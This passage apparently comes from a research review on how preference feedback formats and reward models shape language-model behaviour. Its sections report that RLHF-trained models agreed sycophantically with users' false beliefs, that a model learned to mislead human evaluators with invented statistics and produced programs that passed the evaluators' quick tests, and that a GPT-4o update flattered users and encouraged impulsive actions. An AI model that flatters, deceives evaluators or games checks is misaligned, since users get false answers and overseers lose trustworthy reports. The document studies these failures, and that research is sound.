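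Li and colleagues also retrained the earlier methods on their data. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for judges built from two models.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Matching human reasons, using only the 12,000 pairs with critiques | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Bonus from human critiques, predicted for the other pairs | 66.3% | 67.2% |
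| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The two earlier methods barely helped here and sometimes hurt, which casts some doubt on the gains their inventors reported. But researchers usually tune their own method more than the ones they compare it with.

EnGRICH's advantage depends more on continuing to train the helper that writes the lists than on handing the detailed marks back to the judge. If the Gemma judge doesn't get the marks back, its average falls only from 70.3% to 69.3%. If the helper stops learning after its initial training on human critiques, the average falls to 66.7%, which is below training on choices alone. The human critiques gave the helper a useful start, but most of its later training data had only recorded choices.

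The method did improve the judge's reasons. With it, 17% of the Gemma judge's right choices came with a flawed critique, compared with 26% when the score for critiques was removed. Another test measured how well policies trained with the different judges followed instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. The original policy followed all the instructions on 84.8% of prompts. Training with the choices-only judge lowered this to 83.7%, even though the policy's scores from AI judges rose on two other tests. Training with the EnGRICH judge raised it to 87.1%. The differences are small, but they suggest that better reasons can improve more than a policy's scores from AI judges.

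A robotics paper, *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tests more cleanly what a score leaves out. In imitation learning, a program learns by copying demonstrations. The researchers added comments to demonstrations of eight simulated tasks, such as parking a car or pushing blocks. A rule-based program wrote the comments, which described the robot's progress, whether its action was good, and how it should move instead. The researchers then trained the same kind of policy separately on the full comments, the comments reduced to categories, and the comments reduced to a single reward.

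| Information added to the demonstrations | Success at pushing blocks | Average over eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 71.8% |
| A single reward | 38.8% | 73.3% |
| Categories | 40.4% | 74.2% |
| Full comments | 47.2% | 79.2% |

The single reward kept only about a fifth of the average benefit of the comments. The categories did little better overall, although they beat the full comments on two of the eight tasks.

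Detail helped only when it was accurate and easy to learn from. On a box-closing task, the policy succeeded 80.4% of the time with the original comments. When the researchers attached the comments to the wrong actions, success fell to 55.6%, about the same as with no comments (54.8%). Success was 68.0% with accurate but wordy comments and 55.2% with comments written by OpenAI's o4-mini, whose advice on how to move matched the rule-based program's only 19% of the time.

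## How does optimization magnify a small bias in the feedback?

If 55% of annotators prefer a wrong answer, a model trained on their choices may give that answer far more than 55% of the time. A small difference in the reward model's scores can become a large difference in how often the trained model gives each answer. The size of the effect depends on the penalty for diverging from the starting model, how often that model already gave the wrong answer, and the feedback format.

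### From 55% of choices to 88% of answers

Suppose the starting model answers the moons question with A ("Probably Saturn") half the time and with B ("Jupiter") the other half, and B wins 55% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model then scores B higher than A by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

Let $p$ be B's share of the trained model's answers and $p_0$ its share at the start. Training tries to maximize the average reward minus the usual penalty:

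$$p\,r_B + (1-p)\,r_A - \beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{(r_B-r_A)/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponent is 2.0 and the odds of B rise from 1:1 to 7.4:1, which is a share of 88%. With any number of possible answers, the best policy weights each one in the same way:

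$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) describes this as pooling two opinions, the starting model's and the reward model's. The first has a weight of 1 and the second $1/\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the reward model's opinion counts ten times as much.

The table shows B's final share for different penalties and starting points, always with the same 55% preference.

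| $\beta$ | B starts at 50% | B starts at 10% | B starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% | 36% |

A model that almost always gets the question right is fairly safe unless the penalty is weak. Real training usually stops short of the best possible policy, so these figures show where the reward pushes the model but may overstate how far it gets.

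When $\beta$ is 1 and both answers start out equally likely, the model reproduces the annotators' split. A smaller $\beta$ exaggerates the split, and with no penalty the model would always give the majority's answer, even if the majority were only 51%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that this exaggeration can happen even if the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly. They propose a different penalty that makes the model's answers match the split in preferences, which seems right for matters of taste. On the moons question, though, it would leave B at 55%, when the right share is zero.

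Magnification is also useful when the majority is right. If 55% of annotators chose the correct answer, A, the same training would raise it to 88%. The most important factor is therefore which answer the feedback favors.

### How the format changes the gap

Suppose 11 of 20 annotators rate the two answers like the earlier annotator who missed the error (3 for A and 6 for B), and 9 rate them like the one who caught it (6 for A and 2 for B). A reward model trained on the average ratings would score A 0.15 points higher than B, although most annotators preferred B. The table compares this with the other formats. Each rubric score is the average of the scores on the criteria used.

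| Format | B's lead over A | B's share at $\beta = 0.1$, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 0.20 | 88% |
| Rating, 1 to 7 | −0.15 | 18% |
| Rubric: accuracy, clarity, directness | 2.35 | over 99% |
| Rubric: accuracy only | 0.05 | 62% |

Ratings favor A here, but they would favor B too if more than 57% of annotators missed the error. The full rubric does worst because every annotator gives B top marks for style.

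However, the leads are in different units. If the rating scale ran from 10 to 70 instead of 1 to 7, A's lead would be 1.5 points, and B's share would fall to almost zero without any change in opinion. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. A developer who switches formats therefore has to choose $\beta$ again, and comparing two formats at the same $\beta$ could be misleading.

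Some training methods ignore the size of the lead. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, samples a group of answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. When a group contains only two different scores, the gap between them cancels out, so a lead of 0.05 pushes the model as hard as a lead of 2.35. Vojnovic and Yun show that with groups of two answers, GRPO depends only on which answer scored higher.

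Best-of-N also depends only on the order of the scores. If B scores even slightly higher than A and the starting model produces each half the time, best-of-4 returns B unless all four samples are A, so it returns B 94% of the time. With these methods, a richer format can help only if it changes which answer scores highest.

### When does training increase sycophancy?

A user might ask, "Which planet has the most moons? I think it's Jupiter." Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a false belief like this one. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. In the notation used here, the best policy's rate of agreement changes by

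$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathrm{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers. The rate rises exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones. For the moons question, the weights are 7.4 for B and 1 for A if we set A's score to zero. The covariance is 1.61 and the average weight is 4.22, so B's share rises by 38 points, from 50% to 88%.

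If the penalty is strong enough to keep the model close to its starting point, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher average score than corrections. With a weaker penalty, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while one in ten agreeing answers is especially charming and scores 2, and the rest score 0. Corrections then average 1 and agreeing answers average 0.2. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, training with $\beta = 1$ lowers that rate to 38%, but training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to over 99%, because the model learns to give the charming answer. A developer who tested only the stronger penalty would conclude that this reward model reduces sycophancy.

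Shapira and colleagues then trace the scores back to the annotators. If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections when the average log-odds of an agreeing answer beating a correction are positive. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the rest are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward model gives corrections a slightly higher average score.

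The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can fit any pattern, and training that reaches the best policy. If people's choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the researchers can guarantee the result only when the bias is large compared with the reward model's errors.

They also tested whether the condition predicts what happens in practice. For each of several thousand prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Public reward models trained on human comparisons gave the supportive answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When best-of-N was applied to another model's answers, the selected answers became more sycophantic on those prompts as $N$ grew and less sycophantic on the others. The prediction held, but the 30–40% figure is only a rough guide to how often reward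 models favor falsehood. The two sets of instructions may have produced different tones as well as different claims. Also, one of the paper's example prompts asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, so it contains no factual error to correct.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that feedback is most sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the false belief. A user who gives a thumbs-up is judging an answer to their own prompt, while a hired annotator usually compares answers to someone else's.

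### Can a developer subtract the bias?

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda = \beta \ln \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}$$

where $m_{\text{agree}}$ and $m_{\text{correct}}$ are the average weights of the two kinds of answer. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is necessary. For the moons question, $\lambda$ is 0.1 × ln 7.4, or 0.20, which exactly cancels B's lead. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this correction produces the one closest to what training would otherwise have reached.

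But B's share would only return to 50%, because the correction doesn't fix mistakes the model was already making. The correction also requires a program to detect agreement and a way to tell which prompts contain a false belief. Without the latter, the model would lose reward for agreeing with users who are right. The model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance by endorsing a belief through what it chooses to mention. The researchers did not train a model with the correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

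Penalizing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The same training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty seems to have caused both changes.

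A developer who checked only for length would have thought the correction had worked. The researchers examined 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to rule out such a substitution. They recommend measuring confidence, sycophancy and correctness in a policy's answers after training, along with the targeted bias. *BA-DPO* (2026) also reports that correcting for length left a second bias in place.

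Training on ties can reduce several biases at once. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) show in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that models can learn irrelevant features from standard training even with unlimited data, partly because those features tend to accompany good answers. They propose training on ties as well. If a tie counts as half a vote each way, the loss is lowest when both answers get the same score. A tie between a confident answer and an equally good hedged one would therefore teach the reward model to ignore confidence. But someone has to recognize that the answers are equally good. A reply to *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a post about the paper, acknowledges that ties can't take a model beyond the most careful judgment available.

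### What if the labels are simply noisy?

Random mistakes have no preferred direction, so they mostly weaken the reward. After finding that people rarely noticed when someone had swapped their choices, Wu tested how many swapped labels a reward model can tolerate. Using about 161,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers published by Anthropic, Wu reversed the winner and loser in 10% to 50% of the training pairs and trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion). An answer counted as correct if the original annotator had chosen it.

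For DeBERTa, the average gap between the winner's and loser's scores halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong; for Gemma, it halved at about 33%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the winner scored higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It dropped to chance, a fall of 17.4 points, only at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

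Random label errors can shrink the score gap between two responses without changing accuracy. If 90% of annotators prefer response A to response B, the Bradley-Terry gap is 2.2. Swapping 20% of the labels at random leaves A winning 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) but cuts the gap to 1.05, less than half its original size. Accuracy is unchanged because A is still ahead.

Halving the signal is therefore less serious than it sounds. If every gap had shrunk by the same proportion, a developer could have undone the change by choosing a smaller $\beta$. But the gaps did not all shrink equally, and three of Wu's other results are more worrying.

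Wrong labels do more damage on pairs whose responses are close in score. Swapping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while swapping them on the furthest 30% left it largely intact. With the close pairs swapped, DeBERTa disagreed with its cleanly trained version on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% when the same number of pairs were swapped at random. Real annotators probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but this test reversed every one of those pairs, which is harsher than ordinary confusion would be.

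Second, the scores became more closely tied to answer length. The correlation between the two rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. With 50% swapped, it fell back to 0.15, but the correlation between their ranks was 0.39. (The paper's main text describes a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, which mixes the two measures.) Noise in the labels can therefore make a reward model rely more on a superficial feature such as length, even if the annotators' mistakes had nothing to do with it.

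Third, swapping labels made the reward models worse at choosing answers. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to pick the best, and measured quality with a reward model trained on the original labels. Selection with clean labels raised the quality score by 0.335, but with half the labels swapped the gain was about zero. The bad reward models' own scores still rose steadily with the number of answers. The top score can't fall as answers are added, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first 32. A developer who watches only the reward would see the same apparent progress from a useless reward model as from a good one.

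Wu did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, and measured quality with another reward model rather than against known facts. The original labels were also noisy. Wu's participants agreed with them on only 56% of pairs, so the swapped labels added to an unknown number of existing mistakes.

### When the model writes the answers that people compare

The policy usually generates the answers in its own training data, so its tendencies affect which answers annotators can choose between. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how this can reinforce a bias that the annotators don't share.

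The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer prompts containing "can you" in one of two ways. About half the time it gave a helpful answer that kept mentioning "AI", whatever the topic. Otherwise it gave an unhelpful or harmful answer without the word. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. In 41.2% of the pairs only the best answer mentioned AI, and in 0.1% only the worst did.

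When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 pairs of similar answers, it preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But the comparisons recorded only which answer won, and a reward model trained on them preferred the "AI" version of similar answers 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of the model's answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%. Direct preference optimization did the same, and best-of-16 raised the share from 20% to 60%. GPT-4.1 also judged that the answers had improved, so a developer who checked only quality would have seen only the improvement.

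A survey found the same pattern in human choices. Twenty people recruited online each read 50 prompts and picked the best and worst of four answers to each. Of the 993 usable results, 36.1% had "AI" only in the best answer and 1.3% only in the worst. Although the participants were reacting sensibly to quality, their choices would still have taught a reward model to give higher scores to answers containing the word. The survey checked only the human labels; the training experiments used comparisons from GPT-4.1 instead.

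Best-of-16 tripled the share of answers containing the word "AI", from 11% to 33%, even when those answers were only slightly better than the others. The share did not rise when the two kinds were about equally good. Training on the biased comparisons also raised the share in two models without the built-in habit, from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

A confident tone could spread in the same way, even if annotators always chose the correct answer. If a model sounds more confident when it is right, the answers they choose will also tend to sound confident. But Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias into their model, and they say whether the problem arises in ordinary training is still an open question.

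Better reward models were not enough to stop the word "AI" from spreading. The researchers tried four outside reward models that gave lower scores to answers containing the word than to otherwise similar answers without it. Best-of-N still increased its use, because the helpful answers were the ones that contained it. Three reward models designed to resist such biases didn't solve the problem either. Two of them slowed the spread of the word, but the answers then improved less. The answers also improved less when the researchers repeatedly collected new comparisons from the trained model.

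All of these methods choose among answers the model already writes, and this model rarely wrote a helpful answer without the word. A written critique could be more useful because someone can ask for a revision that keeps the advice and drops the references to AI. The revision would give annotators an option missing from the model's original answers. Hahm and colleagues did not test critiques.

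## Has training on human approval made models persuasive but wrong?

There is some evidence that training on human approval makes models more persuasive without making them more accurate. But the best-known experiment has serious flaws, and it is unclear how much of the sycophancy in released chatbots comes from human judgments.

### Wrong answers that pass a quick check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice in writing. Three to five people with no time limit had already settled the right answer to each question. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a coding problem, and the program was correct if it passed every test for that problem,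 about 34 tests on average.

The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments. The other had learned from pairwise comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers to their own prompts. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so as a stand-in the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

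Thirty-five people hired online then judged the arguments, spending up to three minutes on each, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, spending up to ten minutes on each. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and they could look at the passage or run the code. But the passages were close to 4,000 words long, which most people need about a quarter of an hour to read, so three minutes was only enough to skim. The table shows how often the judges accepted a wrong answer, on items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

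| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, pairwise comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models were hardly more accurate after training, but the share of their answers that people accepted rose by 6 to 14 percentage points overall. With the reward model trained on judgments of arguments, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

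The evaluators remained careful, using the full three minutes for the questions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. The question-answering model had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more convincing evidence. In one case it made up statistics, and an evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics" supported the answer. The programs had become harder to read but better at passing the evaluators' own tests. One program passed all of those tests but only 27% of the official ones.

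Wen and colleagues also trained models to be correct, and when those models were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The two kinds of human feedback raised the acceptance of wrong answers by almost the same amount (24.1 and 23.5 points). This doesn't rule out an effect of format, because the feedback came from different people judging different material, and both reward models had the same handicap.

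### Could the model have known the right answer?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that neither reward model had access to the passage. The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself.

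The policy had a similar problem because the code cut off each passage after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it classified 86% to 88% of the questions as impossible to answer after the cut. So the policy usually lacked the information needed to find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it either. When the critics ran the original code, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others, and wrote an argument for it.

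The critics then fixed one of the three settings, in which the reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena comparisons. They gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original setup, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

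Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately. They said that annotators often can't check a long text in the time they have, that the judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the full passages either, and that not every company can afford to train models on long texts. Chandna and colleagues object that the earlier judges had other information to use, and that Wen and colleagues' paper presents its setup as ordinary RLHF without mentioning these restrictions.

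The reply is more convincing for the reward model than for the policy. Many annotators judge answers they can't check, and an annotator who knows nothing about moons is in much the same position as a reward model that hasn't read the passage. But a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a text would normally let it read the text. This matters a lot because a model that can find the right answer can often earn approval by giving it, while one that can't find it can earn more approval only by becoming more persuasive.

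The critics left much untested, partly because each run took eight expensive processors about three days. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining wrong answers would fool people more often than before. They also did not rerun the programming task, or the question-answering task with the other reward model. The code had cut off about 30% of the programming problems, and it limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Still, most of the problems fit, so the programming result is probably more reliable than the question-answering result.

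One of the critics' own runs is also compatible with the original claim. They restored the shortened passages but kept the newer model and the reasoning step. Accuracy stayed near 50%, and the critics concluded that the model was no longer exploiting the reward, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls. But Wen and colleagues' main finding, that people accepted more answers although accuracy did not improve, doesn't require accuracy to fall. A model whose reward rises while it keeps guessing may well be learning to persuade, though only a test with human evaluators could show whether it is.

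The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that models learn to persuade when they can't answer correctly and nobody can check their answers, but poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.

### Do people prefer answers that agree with the user?

An annotator's feedback could also favor wrong answers because they match what the user already believes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave the first detailed account of this in preference data. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices, and had GPT-4 record how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. They then predicted the choices with the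 formula

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they don't differ. The weight $\alpha_i$ shows how much the feature matters. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the gap between the scores broken down into named features.

Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, enough to turn an even split into a 56% preference. Optimization can amplify even a small preference. If people prefer one kind of answer 55% of the time, a model can end up giving that kind 88% of the time.

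The researchers also tested cases where agreeing with the user conflicted with the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. For each, they generated 4,096 answers that agreed with the user and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2, which was itself trained on a mix of human and AI judgments, scored this sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

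Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's conversation, so they had no belief of their own to defend. In the moons example, answer A is close to a bare correction, and it would probably do better against "Jupiter" if it said that Saturn has more moons even though Jupiter is larger.

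Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers conformed less to users' mistaken beliefs and repeated fewer of their mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

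The same reward model selected less sycophantic answers when the conversation began with a request for truthful responses. It could evidently identify some truthful answers that it did not normally prefer, so part of the problem was the criterion it used to judge them.

### When is agreement a mistake?

Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, so *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), separated users' valid claims from their invalid and contested ones. An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash, scored how agreeable each answer was, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit agreement). The same grading method was also used for a simpler measure, whether an answer agreed inappropriately, and those results matched the researchers' own labels about 92% of the time. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred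 answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Who judged | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of a user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users, on their own prompts | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

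The researchers call these preferences weak, mainly because the two answers were often equally agreeable. But when one answer was more agreeable, people chose it about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. A 59% preference would matter in training if it also applied when the user was wrong.

Often the user's claim didn't need correcting. For valid factual claims, the gap was +14.5 points in HH-RLHF and +14.2 in Chatbot Arena, which is what a developer would want. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred answers that challenged the user.

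Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the instructions and the annotator's role explain part of this difference. Chatbot Arena users pick the answer they like better. Community Alignment was designed to study people's differing values, so its annotators may have thought more about what a good answer should do. The pattern also fits Shapira and colleagues' suspicion that feedback favors sycophancy most when people judge answers to their own prompts. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was larger for consequential claims (16.3 points) than for trivial ones (7.8), while in HH-RLHF it was smaller (2.9 versus 12.5).

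However, the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers, so the study can't isolate the effect of the annotator's role. All three datasets record choices between answers, and the researchers did not check whether the same people would have favored agreement less when rating or criticizing answers.

If users are usually right, the answer that agrees with them will usually be the better one, and a reward model may learn to reward agreement itself, even when the user is wrong.

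### Which stage of training is responsible?

Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training, but few have measured sycophancy at earlier stages. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured it in three small open models whose developers released a copy from each stage. The table shows each model's sycophancy rate after the main stages, in order: pre-training on ordinary text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training.

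| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 66%, 53%, 48% | 78%, 61%, 64% | 59%, 51%, 45% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71%, 92%, 92% | 72%, 80%, 82% | 72%, 85%, 92% |
| Validates the user when asked for advice | 41%, 77%, 74% | 53%, 84%, 88% | 48%, 75%, 74% |

Most of the sycophancy was in place before preference training, which increased it in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increases came earlier, when the models learned to give advice in the style of a chatbot. (The advice test also counts indirectness, so part of that increase may just be politeness.)

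Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of activity inside each model associated with agreeing with the user, and measured how strongly different examples triggered it. Fine-tuning examples triggered it about as much as preference examples did, and there were 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. But within the preference data, the winning answers triggered it more than the losing ones in all three models, so preference training did push toward agreement.

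One limitation of the study, which is hard to get around, is that many of the fine-tuning examples were written by stronger models that had already been through preference training. Sycophancy that appears to start with fine-tuning could therefore come from human preferences that shaped an earlier model.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that preference training played a much bigger role in one of the same models, OLMo 3. They challenged the model's correct answers to factual multiple-choice questions with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or "I think you are wrong." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterward.

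Almost nothing in OLMo 3's preference data looked sycophantic. For about half of the pairs, nobody had judged the answers. The developers had a large model and a small model each write an answer, and they labeled the large model's answer as the winner. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to pushback, and OLMo 3 seems to have learned this habit even though the answers it learned from didn't show it.

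To test this, Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on pairs written by different combinations of large and small models. They could predict a trained model's sycophancy fairly well from

$$\ln \frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

where $s_C$ is the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the winning answers, and $s_R$ that of the model that wrote the losing ones. This number accounted for 76% of the variation. Training on the original large-and-small pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the winners and losers, it fell to 0.6%.

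Larger models also tend to be more sycophantic, so some of the correlation might reflect other differences between large and small models. But the experiment shows that choosing whose answers win can change a behavior that the answers don't display. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer won 10.6% of the time, so anyone who read the pairs would have expected the data to reduce sycophancy. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't help. Training on the winning answers alone produced less than half the increase.

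Both studies found that preference training made OLMo 3 more likely to abandon correct answers and Tülu 3 slightly less likely. They disagree about the size of the effect on OLMo 3, an increase of 3 points in one study and 20 in the other. Differences between the tests probably explain much of this gap. Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with citations, and OLMo 3 gave in to them 61% of the time even before preference training, which left less room for an increase.

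We can't learn much about human annotators from either study, because GPT-4.1 judged most of OLMo 3's other pairs and an AI also judged Tülu 3's. The results therefore don't establish whether human feedback is responsible. They do show that a developer could collect perfect judgments of every answer and still pass on a bad habit from the models that wrote the answers.

Some sycophancy also arises after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a description of the user before a question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. They found a smaller increase, 3.0 points, from training a small model on an AI judge's rubrics that emphasized values such as supportiveness.

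### What went wrong with ChatGPT's thumbs

The clearest case involving real users is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

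OpenAI had added users' clicks to the reward. It considers them useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but says they can also favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not publish results for a version without the clicks.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may like an enthusiastic answer and immediately click to approve it. They won't know for months whether it was good advice, and by then nobody will ask them to rate it. Immediate feedback has this problem whether users choose between two answers or score them from 1 to 7.

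OpenAI's tests before the release are at least as informative as the training. The company let a small number of users try the new model and looked at their clicks, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how much they used it. The results were good. If users' approval had helped make the model too agreeable, more approval was unlikely to reveal the problem. The side-by-side choices apparently didn't reveal it either, although OpenAI gives no separate figures for them.

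The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model's behavior felt slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it, so the company went with the positive results. The testers' comments were closer to critiques than to clicks, which may be why they revealed a problem that didn't show up in the numbers. But the testers were also experienced, knew OpenAI's guidelines, and weren't looking for support in their own lives, so we can't attribute the difference to the format alone.

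### What happens when persuasion is the goal?

Researchers have tried to make chatbots as persuasive as possible, which developers don't normally do. The result shows what might happen if approval came to depend mostly on persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 adults in the UK discuss political issues with AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

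The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a chatbot wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, depending on the study, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, which is best-of-N with a change of opinion as the reward. They also fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. An AI model with web search checked the chatbots' factual claims, and its accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

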